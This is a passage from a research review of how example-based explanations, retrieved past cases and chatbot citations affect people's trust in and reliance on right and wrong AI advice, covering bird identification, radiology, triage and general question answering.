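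| Wrong on one or neither | 23 of 55 (42%) | 14 of 55 (25%) |

When the AI's current answer was wrong, people improved on their own first answers if the AI had also been wrong on both examples. Otherwise, its wrong answer made their answers worse. The examples therefore protected people mainly when they gave an obvious warning, and a single past error was not enough. With one error in the pair, participants finished with the right answer in 5 of 22 decisions, about the same rate as with no errors (9 of 33).

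Participants may have responded to the true labels more than to the AI's record. If the AI wrongly predicted that two similar people earned more than $50,000, the display also showed that both earned less. One participant reported trusting the true labels of similar examples more than the AI's predictions. This matters in medicine and law, where a case database may record what happened to each patient or tenant but not what the model would have predicted for them.

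Users could not get either warning from Wang and Yin's examples, because the display followed the same pattern whether the AI's current prediction was right or wrong. According to Chen and colleagues, it always contained one example from the class the AI had predicted and one from a different class, and the AI had classified both correctly. Users could only judge which example was closer to the current case, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this way of choosing examples did not always produce close matches.

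Morrison and colleagues provide the best evidence that contradiction matters, because they varied it within one experiment. Their search returned the most similar photographs, regardless of species. In one case, the AI called a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, but all three similar photographs showed Tennessee warblers. The researchers selected some cases in which all three photographs matched the AI's answer and others in which at least two did not. When experts had first answered correctly and the AI then gave wrong advice, they were almost twice as likely to keep their answer if the photographs did not match the advice.

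Someone who doubts the AI whenever the examples conflict with its answer will also reject some good advice. When experts started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they accepted its correction 56% of the time with matching photographs and 40% with mismatched ones (p = 0.10). Among non-experts, the figures were 91% and 65% (p = 0.01).

How much good advice users lose this way depends on how often the examples conflict with right answers. Morrison and colleagues made mismatched photographs equally common with right and wrong advice, so a mismatch by itself was no evidence that the AI was wrong. Experts could still learn from looking closely, because the mismatched photographs beside wrong advice showed the bird's true species about 60% of the time. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, two past errors appeared only beside wrong answers. A designer needs to use real cases to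 check how often a warning appears beside right answers.

The labels for these displays can be confusing. Morrison and colleagues call an example-based explanation correct if the photographs match the AI's answer, even when that answer is wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, a 2026 paper, reports that incorrect explanations decreased accuracy in Morrison's experiment, particularly among non-experts. But when the AI's advice was wrong, the "incorrect" photographs were the ones that helped experts. Casolin and colleagues call a pair of examples high-quality if both birds belong to the species the AI named. Ten of their 12 pairs met this standard, so when the AI named the wrong species, both examples usually showed that species.

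### Whether people could judge similarity

If examples are unlabelled, only someone who can identify what they show can notice that they contradict the advice. An expert may see that three photographs show Tennessee warblers, while a novice sees three small yellowish birds that resemble the one in question. When the advice was wrong, non-experts in Morrison and colleagues' experiment kept only 4% of their correct first answers if the photographs matched the advice and 6% if they did not. Mismatched photographs therefore gave them no measurable protection, although these percentages rest on few decisions because non-experts seldom started with the right answer.

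Some bird species are hard for almost anyone to tell apart by eye. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) lists the birds that most often misled people in another experiment. When a classifier took its answer from the most similar photographs, 21 users failed to reject the wrong answer "western gull" for a California gull, and 12 failed to reject "American crow" for a fish crow. Similar photographs help little here because the species look alike in those too.

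However, people could understand the examples and still miss the AI's errors. Casolin and colleagues gave every participant a reference picture of each species so that people who knew little about birds could make comparisons. In a second part of the experiment, participants had to work out from the explanation alone which species the AI would name. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was high-quality, people who saw examples did this 33.6 points better than people who saw only highlighted features. But in the main task, people with examples were more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong suggestion.

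This makes sense if people took resemblance as evidence that the AI was right. Two photographs of a western gull look like a California gull, so a user who compares them carefully may become more convinced of the wrong answer. To catch the error, the user would have to notice a small difference and know that it separates the species. A photograph of a California gull would make that much easier, but a display that shows only examples of the AI's answer doesn't include one.

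Labels reduce the need for knowledge of the task, because anyone can see from them that the AI got two similar cases wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore expected examples with true labels and predictions to be especially useful to people who knew little about the task. The five participants with the lowest unaided accuracy did improve, from 43.8% to 52.5%. But people chosen for an unusually low score tend to do better next time anyway, and these five would have reached 62.5% by accepting every AI answer. The participants were also unusually well prepared to interpret a model's record, since 73% either used machine-learning tools often or considered themselves experts in them.

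### Whether people had their own reason to doubt

Chen and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, and many overruled the AI because of something they already believed. One ignored the AI's prediction for a truck driver after recalling that hauling private goods can pay well. If such beliefs explain why examples worked, people who began with the right answer should have resisted the AI's errors much better than people who began with a wrong one.

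When participants saw examples and the AI's answer was wrong, those whose first answer was right finished with the right answer in 24 of 38 decisions, compared with 10 of 40 for those whose first answer was wrong. This advantage almost disappeared when the AI had also been wrong on both examples, where the figures were 13 of 15 and 7 of 8. When the AI had been wrong on at most one example, they were 11 of 23 and 3 of 32.

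A strong warning therefore helped people even when they had no doubts of their own. Without one, people relied heavily on what they already thought. The numbers are small, and Chen and colleagues did not randomly assign the warnings to questions, so the questions may have differed in other ways. Thinking aloud may also have made participants more careful than usual.

Intuition protected people less when every example supported the AI. In Morrison and colleagues' study, bird experts abandoned 71% of their correct initial answers when a wrong suggestion came with three matching photographs. Casolin and colleagues found the differences in reliance between displays only among their better-performing participants. Such people start with more right answers that a convincing example can make them doubt.

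How a display presents information can also interfere with a person's first impression. Some of Chen and colleagues' participants complained that highlighted words made them think less or led them to scan the colours instead of reading. With examples, participants could look at the current case first and ignore the examples if they already felt sure. Participants whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice 63% of the time with examples and 42% of the time with contributions.

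Wang and Yin chose their two tasks partly to test the effect of prior knowledge. In a pilot study, 83% of people reported knowing more about one task than the other. The effects of explanations differed greatly between the two tasks. Prior knowledge explains only part of the conflict, because Morrison and colleagues' experts responded very differently to matching and mismatched photographs. Whether the display can contradict the AI explains more of the results. Knowledge and intuition affect whether a person notices the contradiction and what they do if there isn't one.

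### Showing examples without a verdict

A designer can also leave out the AI's answer and show only past cases, so that users have no verdict to follow. *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ten specialists and six trainees in orthopaedics. Each doctor looked at 18 X-rays and decided whether the spine was fractured. After each diagnosis, the system showed three similar X-rays with verified diagnoses. Two had the same diagnosis as the doctor's, and one had the opposite. The doctor could then keep or change their diagnosis.

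Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, an increase that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The doctors changed only 16 of their 288 diagnoses, 11 for the better and 5 for the worse. If the cases had no effect on whether changes were right or wrong, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. Six of the ten specialists improved. None of the trainees did, although they rated the cases as more useful.

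Confidence rose more clearly than accuracy. It stayed the same in about half of the decisions, but where it changed, it rose about twice as often as it fell (p = 0.0014). The design may have encouraged this, because the system chose two of the three X-rays to match the doctor's first diagnosis, even when that diagnosis was wrong. Doctors could therefore learn something from how closely each case resembled the patient, but not from how many cases matched their diagnosis.

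Similar X-rays can also mislead doctors when the AI gives no verdict. In one example that Cabitza and colleagues discuss, the patient had a fracture that is hard to see on a plain X-ray, and the most similar cases had no fracture. A doctor who trusted the resemblance might have sent the patient home. In another, the X-ray of a patient without a fracture resembled that of a patient with one, which might have led to an unnecessary scan. As with melanomas, missing a fracture is the more serious error.

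The benefit was small for the effort involved. Doctors saw three past X-rays with each of 288 decisions and made six fewer errors. If the improvement was real, that is one error avoided for every 144 past X-rays shown. Trainees took about four minutes (15%) longer than specialists to complete the task, which implies that specialists spent about a minute and a half on each X-ray, including both diagnoses and the ratings. Because every doctor saw the similar cases, we can't tell from these times how long the cases took to examine.

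Cabitza and colleagues regard some extra effort as useful because it may stop doctors from accepting advice automatically and losing their skills. The doctors in their study found similar cases more useful on X-rays that seemed harder. A system could therefore show similar cases only when the doctor is unsure, which would save effort on easy decisions. However, it would then miss errors that the doctor makes with confidence.

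In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed doctors the AI's diagnosis with four chest X-rays that other physicians had confirmed as examples of that diagnosis. The two factors are that the system must find suitable images and that the doctor must match them to the patient. The method is a form of same-answer retrieval, so even a wrong diagnosis came with four genuine examples of that diagnosis.

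Each of the 69 physicians diagnosed 12 X-rays, three with each kind of display, choosing each diagnosis from 14 options. The AI was right on two-thirds of the X-rays.

| Display | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis with highlighted area | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis with four examples | 69% | 27% |

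The AI's diagnosis accounted for most of the improvement. Over all the X-rays, accuracy was about 38% without AI, 52% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 55% with examples added. Adding examples raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was right and made no difference when it was wrong, but the effect of the AI's correctness on accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. Accuracy with examples was about 70% when the AI was right, a figure that Solomon and colleagues sometimes describe as the overall accuracy.

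Solomon and colleagues infer that doctors fell back on their own expertise when the AI was wrong. The doctors' accuracy is weak evidence of this, as it was for the physicians in the skin experiment, because doctors without AI were right on only 24% of these X-rays.

Doctors' confidence barely differed between displays or between right and wrong advice. Among diagnoses that doctors made with low confidence, about 30% were right with examples, compared with 15% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 10% with highlighting. Solomon and colleagues take this to mean that examples especially help unsure doctors. But doctors rated their confidence after seeing the display, so the three groups may contain different kinds of cases. The figures could also mean that doctors who saw examples were more often unsure about diagnoses they had got right.

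Solomon and colleagues measured accuracy and confidence but not time. In the earlier chest X-ray experiment, physicians took longer with example images than with boxes, and the images did not clearly help them catch more errors. Chen and colleagues' participants also found that examples took effort. Ten preferred examples and eleven preferred the display of contributions, but seven of those eleven decided more accurately with examples. If people can choose their own display, some may pick the easier one and do worse.

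In *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI*, Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) let 16 therapists explore examples before making decisions with an AI that assessed stroke patients' movements. For each new patient, the system showed by default the five most similar past examples, with the AI's outputs, the true labels and how much therapists had agreed. When therapists had explored examples first and then used feature explanations to make decisions, they made a higher share of right decisions and a lower share of wrong ones than with feature explanations alone. The extra time they spent getting to know the AI may account for part of the benefit.

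### Five neighbours that split three to two

A display of five neighbours can give very different impressions depending on which ones the user sees. Suppose the woman of 58 with the aching jaw again asks whether she needs care, and the AI wrongly answers "routine appointment". The store now holds two more patients than before, and her five nearest neighbours, from most to least similar, are:

1. a woman of 61 who needed emergency care;
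2. a woman of 55 who needed emergency care;
3. a man of 49 who needed a routine appointment;
4. a woman of 66 who needed emergency care;
5. a man of 37 who needed a routine appointment.

Three of the five contradict the AI, including the two most similar. The user may see something quite different:

| Design | What the user sees | Apparent balance |
|---|---|---|
| Same-answer retrieval, two cases | Men of 49 and 37, both routine | 2–0 for the AI |
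| Same-answer retrieval, five cases | Both men and three less similar routine patients | 5–0 for the AI |
| Open retrieval, one case | Woman of 61, emergency | 1–0 against the AI |
| Open retrieval, five cases with outcomes | All five neighbours | 3–2 against the AI |
| Open retrieval, five cases without outcomes | Five people with an aching jaw and nausea | None visible |
| Nearest case for each answer | Woman of 61, emergency, and man of 49, routine | 1–1 |

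Asking for more cases makes same-answer retrieval more misleading here, because the system skips three closer emergency patients to find routine ones. Open retrieval hides the conflict if it leaves out the outcomes. Showing both the outcomes and the AI's answers for the neighbours, as Chen and colleagues' display does, may give a stronger warning. Users might see, for example, that the AI answered "routine appointment" for all five and was wrong about three.

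In Cabitza and colleagues' design, the balance of examples depends on the woman's initial choice, so the same records would support either choice. If she initially chooses a routine appointment, she sees the two men and the woman of 61, a 2–1 split in favour of waiting. If she initially chooses emergency care, she sees the women of 61 and 55 and the man of 49, a 2–1 split in favour of going to hospital.

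A 3–2 split against the AI does not mean that the AI is probably wrong. Suppose it is right on 80% of questions like this one, and that such a split occurs with 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Then:

probability the AI is right = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 57%

The split lowers the chance that the AI is right from 80% to 57%. If the split were equally common among right and wrong answers, the chance would stay at 80%, and the woman would learn nothing from it. At 57%, she would still be right to go to hospital, because a 43% chance of needing emergency care is far too high to wait for a routine appointment.

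## Triage and hospital admission decisions

An early test of using past cases to explain triage advice took place at Kern Medical Center in Bakersfield, California. Doyle and Cunningham (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, describe a case-based system that advised on whether infants with bronchiolitis, a viral lung infection, should stay in hospital or go home from the emergency department. With each recommendation, the system showed a past patient, written pros and cons, and an estimate of its confidence. Doyle and Cunningham concluded that these explanations made the system more useful to practitioners.

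Walsh, Doyle and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool*, reproduce a sample of the system's output. The system advised admitting an infant and showed a past case of an older infant who had responded better to treatment but had still needed admission. The text then listed points against this argument. Before treatment, the past infant's chest had been drawing in with each breath, while the current infant's had not, and the current infant had slightly more oxygen in the blood. The text also listed a lower heart rate after treatment, although the table gave 129 for both infants. These points would have given a clinician reasons to hesitate that the past infant's outcome alone would not have given.

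The sample shows that the past infant was admitted but not what happened next. Walsh and colleagues add that admissions depend partly on free beds, how far away the family lives and how reliable the parents seem, and the tool recorded none of these. Two infants may therefore look alike on the screen even if one was admitted only because the family lived far away.

### Choosing a borderline case

The system looked for an infant closer to the boundary between admission and discharge, rather than simply the most similar one, as Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues had proposed in *Explanation oriented retrieval*. To support admission, it looked for an infant who was healthier than the patient but was still admitted, and to support discharge, a sicker infant who went home. The reasoning is the same as with the drinker who was over the limit after four pints, and Doyle's doctoral thesis, *A Knowledge-Light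 Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning*, calls it an a fortiori argument.

Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, explain how the method finds such a case. For each feature and each possible answer, an expert draws a graph that gives a past case more credit if it differs from the current patient in the useful direction. The program then scores every past case whose outcome matches the prediction:

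score = sum of (weight × credit) / sum of weights

Cases with a different outcome score zero. This makes the method a form of same-answer retrieval.

An expert preferred the case chosen by the graph-based method to the nearest case in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest case was identical to the current one. Cummins and Bridge then compared the method with three of their own by asking 30 staff and students which cases they preferred as explanations of drink-driving predictions. The participants preferred the case chosen with the expert's graphs in only 14 of 90 comparisons. Every prediction in that test was correct, so we can't tell whether the more convincing methods would also make wrong predictions more convincing.

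According to Gates and colleagues, participants in Doyle and co-workers' evaluation favoured borderline cases for bronchiolitis, but not for drink-driving or an "e-clinic" task. Doyle and co-workers suspected this was because bronchiolitis is complex.

### When users thought the advice was wrong

The evaluation also included a contrasting case, the most similar patient with the opposite outcome. Gates and colleagues report that it had little effect overall but was useful when participants thought the recommendation was incorrect. Both findings can be true if participants rarely doubted the recommendations. For example, if they doubted 20 of 100 recommendations and the contrasting case raised their ratings by one point on those 20 alone, the average would rise by only 0.2 points.

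For a clinician who thinks an infant could go home, the case of a similar infant who did go home is evidence for that view. This is valuable if the system is wrong to recommend admission, but it may strengthen a mistaken objection if the system is right. The result is not evidence of better calibration, because it concerns recommendations that people thought were wrong, which may not be the ones that were wrong.

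Walsh and colleagues later collected ratings for 109 infants. They withheld the output until each clinician's next shift to keep it from influencing care, so they could not measure reliance. The treating clinicians and two specialists rated whether they agreed with the recommendation and whether the past case was useful. The researchers compared these ratings using kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

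The treating clinicians agreed moderately with each specialist on the recommendation (0.49 and 0.53). They agreed less with them on the usefulness of the past case (0.36 and −0.02), and the two specialists agreed with each other on this no more than chance would predict (−0.01). Two specialists could therefore give a designer very different answers about which past cases are helpful.

People also seem to have judged the tool's advice by their own decision about the infant. Walsh, Thompson and Doyle (2008), in *Comparing the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool*, compared the clinicians with a single reviewer. When a clinician and the reviewer agreed about whether an infant needed admission, they usually agreed about the tool's recommendation too, but when they disagreed about admission, they agreed about the recommendation no more often than chance would predict.

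### Past patients in a language model's prompt

A language model can base a triage decision on records of past patients that the user never sees. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, using emergency records that contained vital signs, a pain rating and the patient's main reason for coming. For each new patient, a program found the 40 most similar past patients and copied their records and triage levels into the prompt. The model then chose a level for the new patient, from 1 (critical) to 5 (not urgent). It uses the examples as a guide, so it needs no retraining.

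Lee and colleagues used records from Korean and US hospitals, along with practice cases from a triage handbook. The table shows how often the model chose the recorded triage level.

| Added to the prompt | Korean patients | US patients | Handbook cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.0% | 56.8% | 78.7% |
| 40 examples not chosen for similarity | 51.8% | 56.3% | 83.1% |
| 40 most similar patients | 71.8% | 67.8% | 82.0% |
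| 40 most similar patients, with step-by-step reasoning | 60.8% | 64.0% | 76.4% |

Showing the model similar patients helped it judge about 115 more of the 580 Korean patients correctly from their hospital records. Examples not chosen for similarity made almost no difference for these patients, so the content of the retrieved cases mattered. Also asking the model to reason step by step reduced the gain.

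The Korean result is more reliable than the US one. Three experts reviewed the Korean triage levels afterwards, and the past patients came from a different hospital. The US levels were nurses' first assessments, which Lee and colleagues consider prone to mistakes. A model that sees 40 such assessments may learn to repeat the nurses' mistakes, which would count as correct answers in this test.

The benefit also depended on the model. With five similar patients in the prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini improved from 49.1% to 62.4% on the US records but fell from 60.4% to 55.4% on the Korean ones. All the models in the study are now old.

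### Why a case that helps the model may not help the user

Patients and triage nurses will not read 40 records before making a decision, so a display would have to show only a few. The records that most improve the model's answer may not be the ones that best help a person check it.

The model's remaining errors may be the ones that its retrieved cases support, so those cases would not alert users to the mistakes. In an invented example, the most similar past patients indicate the right triage level for 70 of 100 new patients. One model ignores them and gets 50 right. If the past cases are equally reliable whether this model is right or wrong, they indicate the right level for 35 of its 50 errors, so a user who saw them would often get a warning. The cases would also wrongly contradict 15 of its 50 correct answers.

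A second model copies the level that the past patients suggest. It is correct for 70 patients, a large improvement, but the past patients support all 30 of its errors, so the user gets no warning. Real models will fall between these two. The more closely a model follows its retrieved cases, the less a user can learn by checking its answer against them, even if the search could return cases with any outcome. The drink-driving system that took its prediction from the nearest case had the same limitation.

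### What the model overlooks

Triage usually happens in conversation, and a model may settle on an answer too early. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Given complete records, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 on a version of kappa that penalises larger errors more heavily. Given nurse-patient conversations instead, all six scored lower and improved little after the first four turns, which contained the chief complaint. Deleting later turns made almost no difference.

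In another test, the models and three expert clinicians could choose when to commit to a triage level. The clinicians tended to wait longer and scored at least 0.887, while the best model scored 0.295. The models could find warning signs in the later turns but did not use them well. In the four models where researchers measured it, the probability given to the correct level fell, on average, as the conversation went on. A language model generated the 50 conversations in this comparison, though the early plateau also appeared in conversations that clinicians wrote.

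This could affect which past cases would help. If the woman with the aching jaw mentions her jaw first and her nausea later, a model may diagnose a dental problem. A search that also gives most weight to the first complaint would find dental patients, whose cases would support the same mistake. A search that gave proper weight to the nausea might find the 61-year-old woman who had a heart attack, and draw attention to what the model had missed. Srirag and colleagues did not test retrieval, so both possibilities are speculative.

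The format of a test also changes how accurate a model appears. In one benchmark, AI that had to choose from a list recommended too little urgency for 51.6% of emergencies. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on 60 cases, asking for either one of four letters or a free-text answer. Free text raised one model's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 10. The third model's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which could be chance. The paper also cites an earlier test on an emergency asthma case, in which GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models were right at most 24% of the time with letters and every time in free text. Two Claude models showed no such difference.

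An experiment on trust should collect the model's errors in the format that users will see, because wrong multiple-choice answers rewritten as chatbot replies might show participants mistakes that the chatbot would rarely make. Free text is also difficult to use because some answers are conditional. One model recommended emergency care above a certain blood pressure and a clinic visit below it, so a user would have to measure their blood pressure before accepting or rejecting the answer.

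### Following advice without trusting it more

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested examples as explanations in a task close to triage. The 121 telehealth clinicians in the study read short case descriptions and looked at photographs of throats. For each patient, they decided whether the patient had strep throat and chose between supportive care, antibiotics and a test.

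Each clinician first used the Centor score, a standard estimate based on age and signs such as fever, to judge four patients. They then used a mock-up of an AI to judge four others. One group saw the AI's accuracy figures, one saw how much each feature of the throat had contributed to its diagnosis, and one saw four earlier photographs, two with the same diagnosis as the AI's and two with the opposite one.

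| Support | Agreed with its diagnosis | Trust (out of 7) | Ordered a test for patients without strep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 42% | 4.95 | 30% |
| AI with accuracy figures | 69% | 4.65 | 45% |
| AI with feature contributions | 63% | 4.62 | 51% |
| AI with examples | 76% | 4.82 | 40% |

Clinicians agreed with the AI more often than with the Centor score, but they trusted the AI significantly less than the score when it came with accuracy figures or feature contributions. When the AI came with examples, the difference in trust was not significant.

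The gap in agreement partly reflects how the researchers measured it. For patients who did have strep, the Centor score gave a probability of only 11% to 17%, but the researchers counted clinicians as agreeing with it only if they diagnosed strep. Many clinicians would reasonably take a 15% chance to mean the patient probably didn't have it. The Centor score also always came first and was shown for different patients.

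The comparison between the AI displays is fairer. Clinicians agreed with the AI significantly more often with examples than with feature contributions (p = 0.004), but their trust ratings did not differ significantly. Examples may therefore have increased agreement with the AI without changing clinicians' reported trust in it. No group saw the AI's diagnosis alone, so the effect of the diagnosis can't be separated from that of the examples.

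A more serious limitation is that the AI was always right, although the clinicians did not know this. They would have scored 100% with any display that persuaded them to accept every AI answer. The opposing photographs were also only a weak challenge to the AI's answer, because the researchers reused the same ones for every patient with the same diagnosis but chose supporting photographs that resembled the patient's throat.

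Even with examples, clinicians wanted a test for 40% of the patients without strep. A clinician who agrees with the AI but still orders a test has not relied on it completely, and the patient loses much of the convenience of a remote appointment.

### What patients and staff base their trust on

Interviews suggest that trust in AI triage depends on much more than the explanation beside an answer. *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage* (Steerling, Svedberg and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews in Sweden with 12 patients and 14 primary care professionals, including eight doctors and three nurses. All had experience with an application that questions patients in a chat and sends staff a report on symptoms, urgency and possible diagnoses. The application uses a network of probabilities, not a language model.

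Both groups said their trust depended on whether patients gave accurate information. Some patients exaggerated their symptoms because they feared they would otherwise never reach a professional. Showing a past case can't correct this, because the search would match the exaggerated account and might return a patient who really was that ill.

Participants' trust also depended on whether the application fitted their idea of clinical expertise. They complained that its standard questions missed the patient's wider situation, and one patient objected that it did not explain why it needed certain information. A past case might help a little with this objection if it showed why a detail mattered. Professionals thought the suggested diagnoses were most useful to less experienced colleagues, but also that users needed experience to avoid trusting the suggestions blindly.

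Many participants, particularly patients, saw no need to question the application because a trusted health service used it and professionals checked its output. "I just take for granted that they know what they are doing," one patient said. Someone who asks a chatbot at home may trust it in the same way, even without these safeguards.

In the online experiments in *Who is more trustworthy?* (Chen, Wang and Qiu, 2026), people trusted human triage doctors more than AI ones. The gap was smaller among people who had adopted AI more readily. Neither the interviews nor these experiments tested whether trust was higher when the triage advice was right.

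### The nearest substitutes for a direct test

None of these studies showed people retrieved patient cases alongside a language model's triage answer and measured whether they trusted or followed the answer. The bronchiolitis studies show what clinicians think of real past cases, but not whether those cases would change a decision. Lee and colleagues measured how often a model errs with retrieved cases in its prompt, without testing whether a nurse would notice the errors.

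The cancer prescription experiment is better evidence about reliance on wrong advice than the strep-throat experiment, because it included wrong recommendations. But its participants were professionals, so we can't infer from their results what the woman with the aching jaw would do if a chatbot showed her a dental patient's case and told her to wait.

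## Citations and trust in general chatbot answers

Many chatbots show web links beside their answers. Like a past case, a link is outside evidence that the user can examine or ignore. Experiments on these citations cover general questions, not triage, but one of them tested evidence unrelated to the answer, a control that the experiments on past patients lacked.

### Relevant and random citations

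In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people recruited online each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which appeared with zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number in brackets, and hovering over it revealed a web address. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

To find relevant citations, a program searched Google for the text of the answer and took the top results. GPT-4 had not used these pages, and searching for a wrong answer could return pages containing the same mistake. For random citations, the program used web addresses it had found for earlier participants' questions.

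Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, but the difference between one and five was not significant. After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, so it was still about 0.1 points higher than with no citations.

Ding and colleagues state that citations increased trust "even when the citations were random", and Chanda and colleagues cite the result in similar terms. The evidence for this claim is weak. The only direct comparison is between uncited answers and answers with random citations that participants checked. The answers with random citations averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for uncited answers (p = 0.38).

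The unadjusted averages suggest a somewhat larger effect. Answers with citations averaged 8.14 overall. If answers with random citations scored 0.27 points below those with relevant ones here too, they averaged about 7.99, or 0.26 points above answers without citations.

Both estimates are uncertain, partly because the analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave ten. If each person's ratings were correlated at 0.3, the true standard errors would be nearly twice the published ones. The benefit of relevant citations would still be statistically significant, but the gap between relevant and random citations would not. Random citations probably raised trust a little, but this experiment does not establish that.

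### Why the random control matters

Random citations serve as a control, like the irrelevant past cases discussed earlier. If they also raise trust, showing citations persuades people without informing them.

Even if people ignore the random links in the control, they could still trust wrong answers more when the links look relevant. Ding and colleagues could not test this because they did not measure accuracy.

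In a larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), US adults saw answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as vaccines and inflation. The 785 people who saw references trusted the answers 0.09 points more on a seven-point scale than the 814 who saw the same text without them. In some answers, the researchers replaced only one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust was just 0.02 points lower with the faulty link, a difference that could be due to chance.

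Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken". But each altered answer had only one bad link, usually a broken one that people would have had to click to notice. The result shows that people overlooked one faulty link, but not that trust would have risen if all the links had been irrelevant.

*Search Arena* (2025) found a similar pattern in people's choices between answers from chatbots with web search. Supporting and irrelevant citations had almost the same association with preference (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). The study did not assign citations at random, so other features of the answers may explain part of the association.

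### A citation as a sign of care

It can be reasonable to trust a cited answer more without opening the link. Checking takes time, and an author who cites a source risks being caught if it does not support the claim. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and gives citations with 90% of its right answers but only 60% of its wrong ones. Then:

probability a cited answer is right = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 86%

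This chatbot's uncited answers would be right only half the time, so users would benefit from noticing whether an answer had citations, even if they never clicked on them.

Links are not evidence that an answer is accurate if the system adds them to every answer. Citations were also no evidence of accuracy in Ding and colleagues' experiment, because the researchers randomly assigned which participants saw them. Participants could not have known this, so their higher trust may have been reasonable. But a designer could exploit that trust by adding links to a poor model's answers.

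### Who checked, and what checking means

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked citations on 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or about 10%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one. The share of people who did so was 25% among those who saw one citation per answer and 58% among those who saw five.

People were counted as checking a citation if they held the mouse over its number, which showed the source's web address but not the page. Some may have done this by accident, especially when there were five citation numbers for the mouse to cross. Even the 10% figure may therefore overstate how often people examined the evidence.

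People had less trust in the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this using the idea of trust as "anti-monitoring", which they take from the philosopher Annette Baier. On this view, we watch people less closely when we trust them, so doubt leads to checking. Their abstract instead describes a decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations", which could suggest that checking caused the doubt.

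Participants chose when to check citations, so checking may have lowered their trust, or low trust may have led them to check. Someone may check an answer that already looks wrong, or may lose trust after seeing that a citation's address is irrelevant. Harder questions could also cause both doubt and checking. To measure the effect of checking, researchers would have to open the source automatically for a random half of the answers. Checking a random citation did not measurably lower people's trust in the chatbot's later answers, which is some evidence against a strong effect.

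People seem to check sources even less in ordinary use. Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Pew found that they clicked a source in Google's AI summaries on 1% of visits to pages with a summary, according to PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users*.

### Sources that could expose a wrong answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how citations affect reliance on right and wrong answers separately, which Ding and colleagues could not do. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from an invented model called Theta. Theta was right on half of the questions, and its answers came with a written explanation, three web links, both or neither.

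| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Discrimination starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most pilot participants got wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, and the difference between these effects was significant (p = 0.002).

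The sources could help because they could contradict Theta. To find links for a wrong answer, the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, why that answer was correct, but the pages it returned were still real, relevant and mostly accurate. Someone who opened a page about Brazil's population could find figures showing that Theta was wrong. Open retrieval of past cases is similar, because the evidence can also conflict with the answer.

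Many chatbot citations are worse than this. One of the AI Overviews that Li and Aral collected gave policies for fighting deflation in response to a question about fighting inflation, and cited an article about deflation. A user who opened the link would have found support for the wrong answer unless they noticed that the article was about the opposite problem.

Adding an explanation to the sources helped people accept right answers but made the sources less effective at guarding against wrong ones. Compared with sources alone, accuracy rose by 6.5 points when Theta was right and fell by 8.7 points when it was wrong. At these rates, adding an explanation leads to more correct decisions overall if Theta is right more than about 57% of the time.

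Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether sources had helped them avoid Theta's errors. When Theta was wrong, sources raised participants' average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Some participants had good reason to be confident because they had found the right answer in a source, but only 32% of the final answers given with sources were correct.

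### How much of the benefit came from clicking

Participants opened at least one source on about a quarter of the questions that came with links, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not click. With no sources on the screen, participants were right 19.5% of the time when Theta was wrong.

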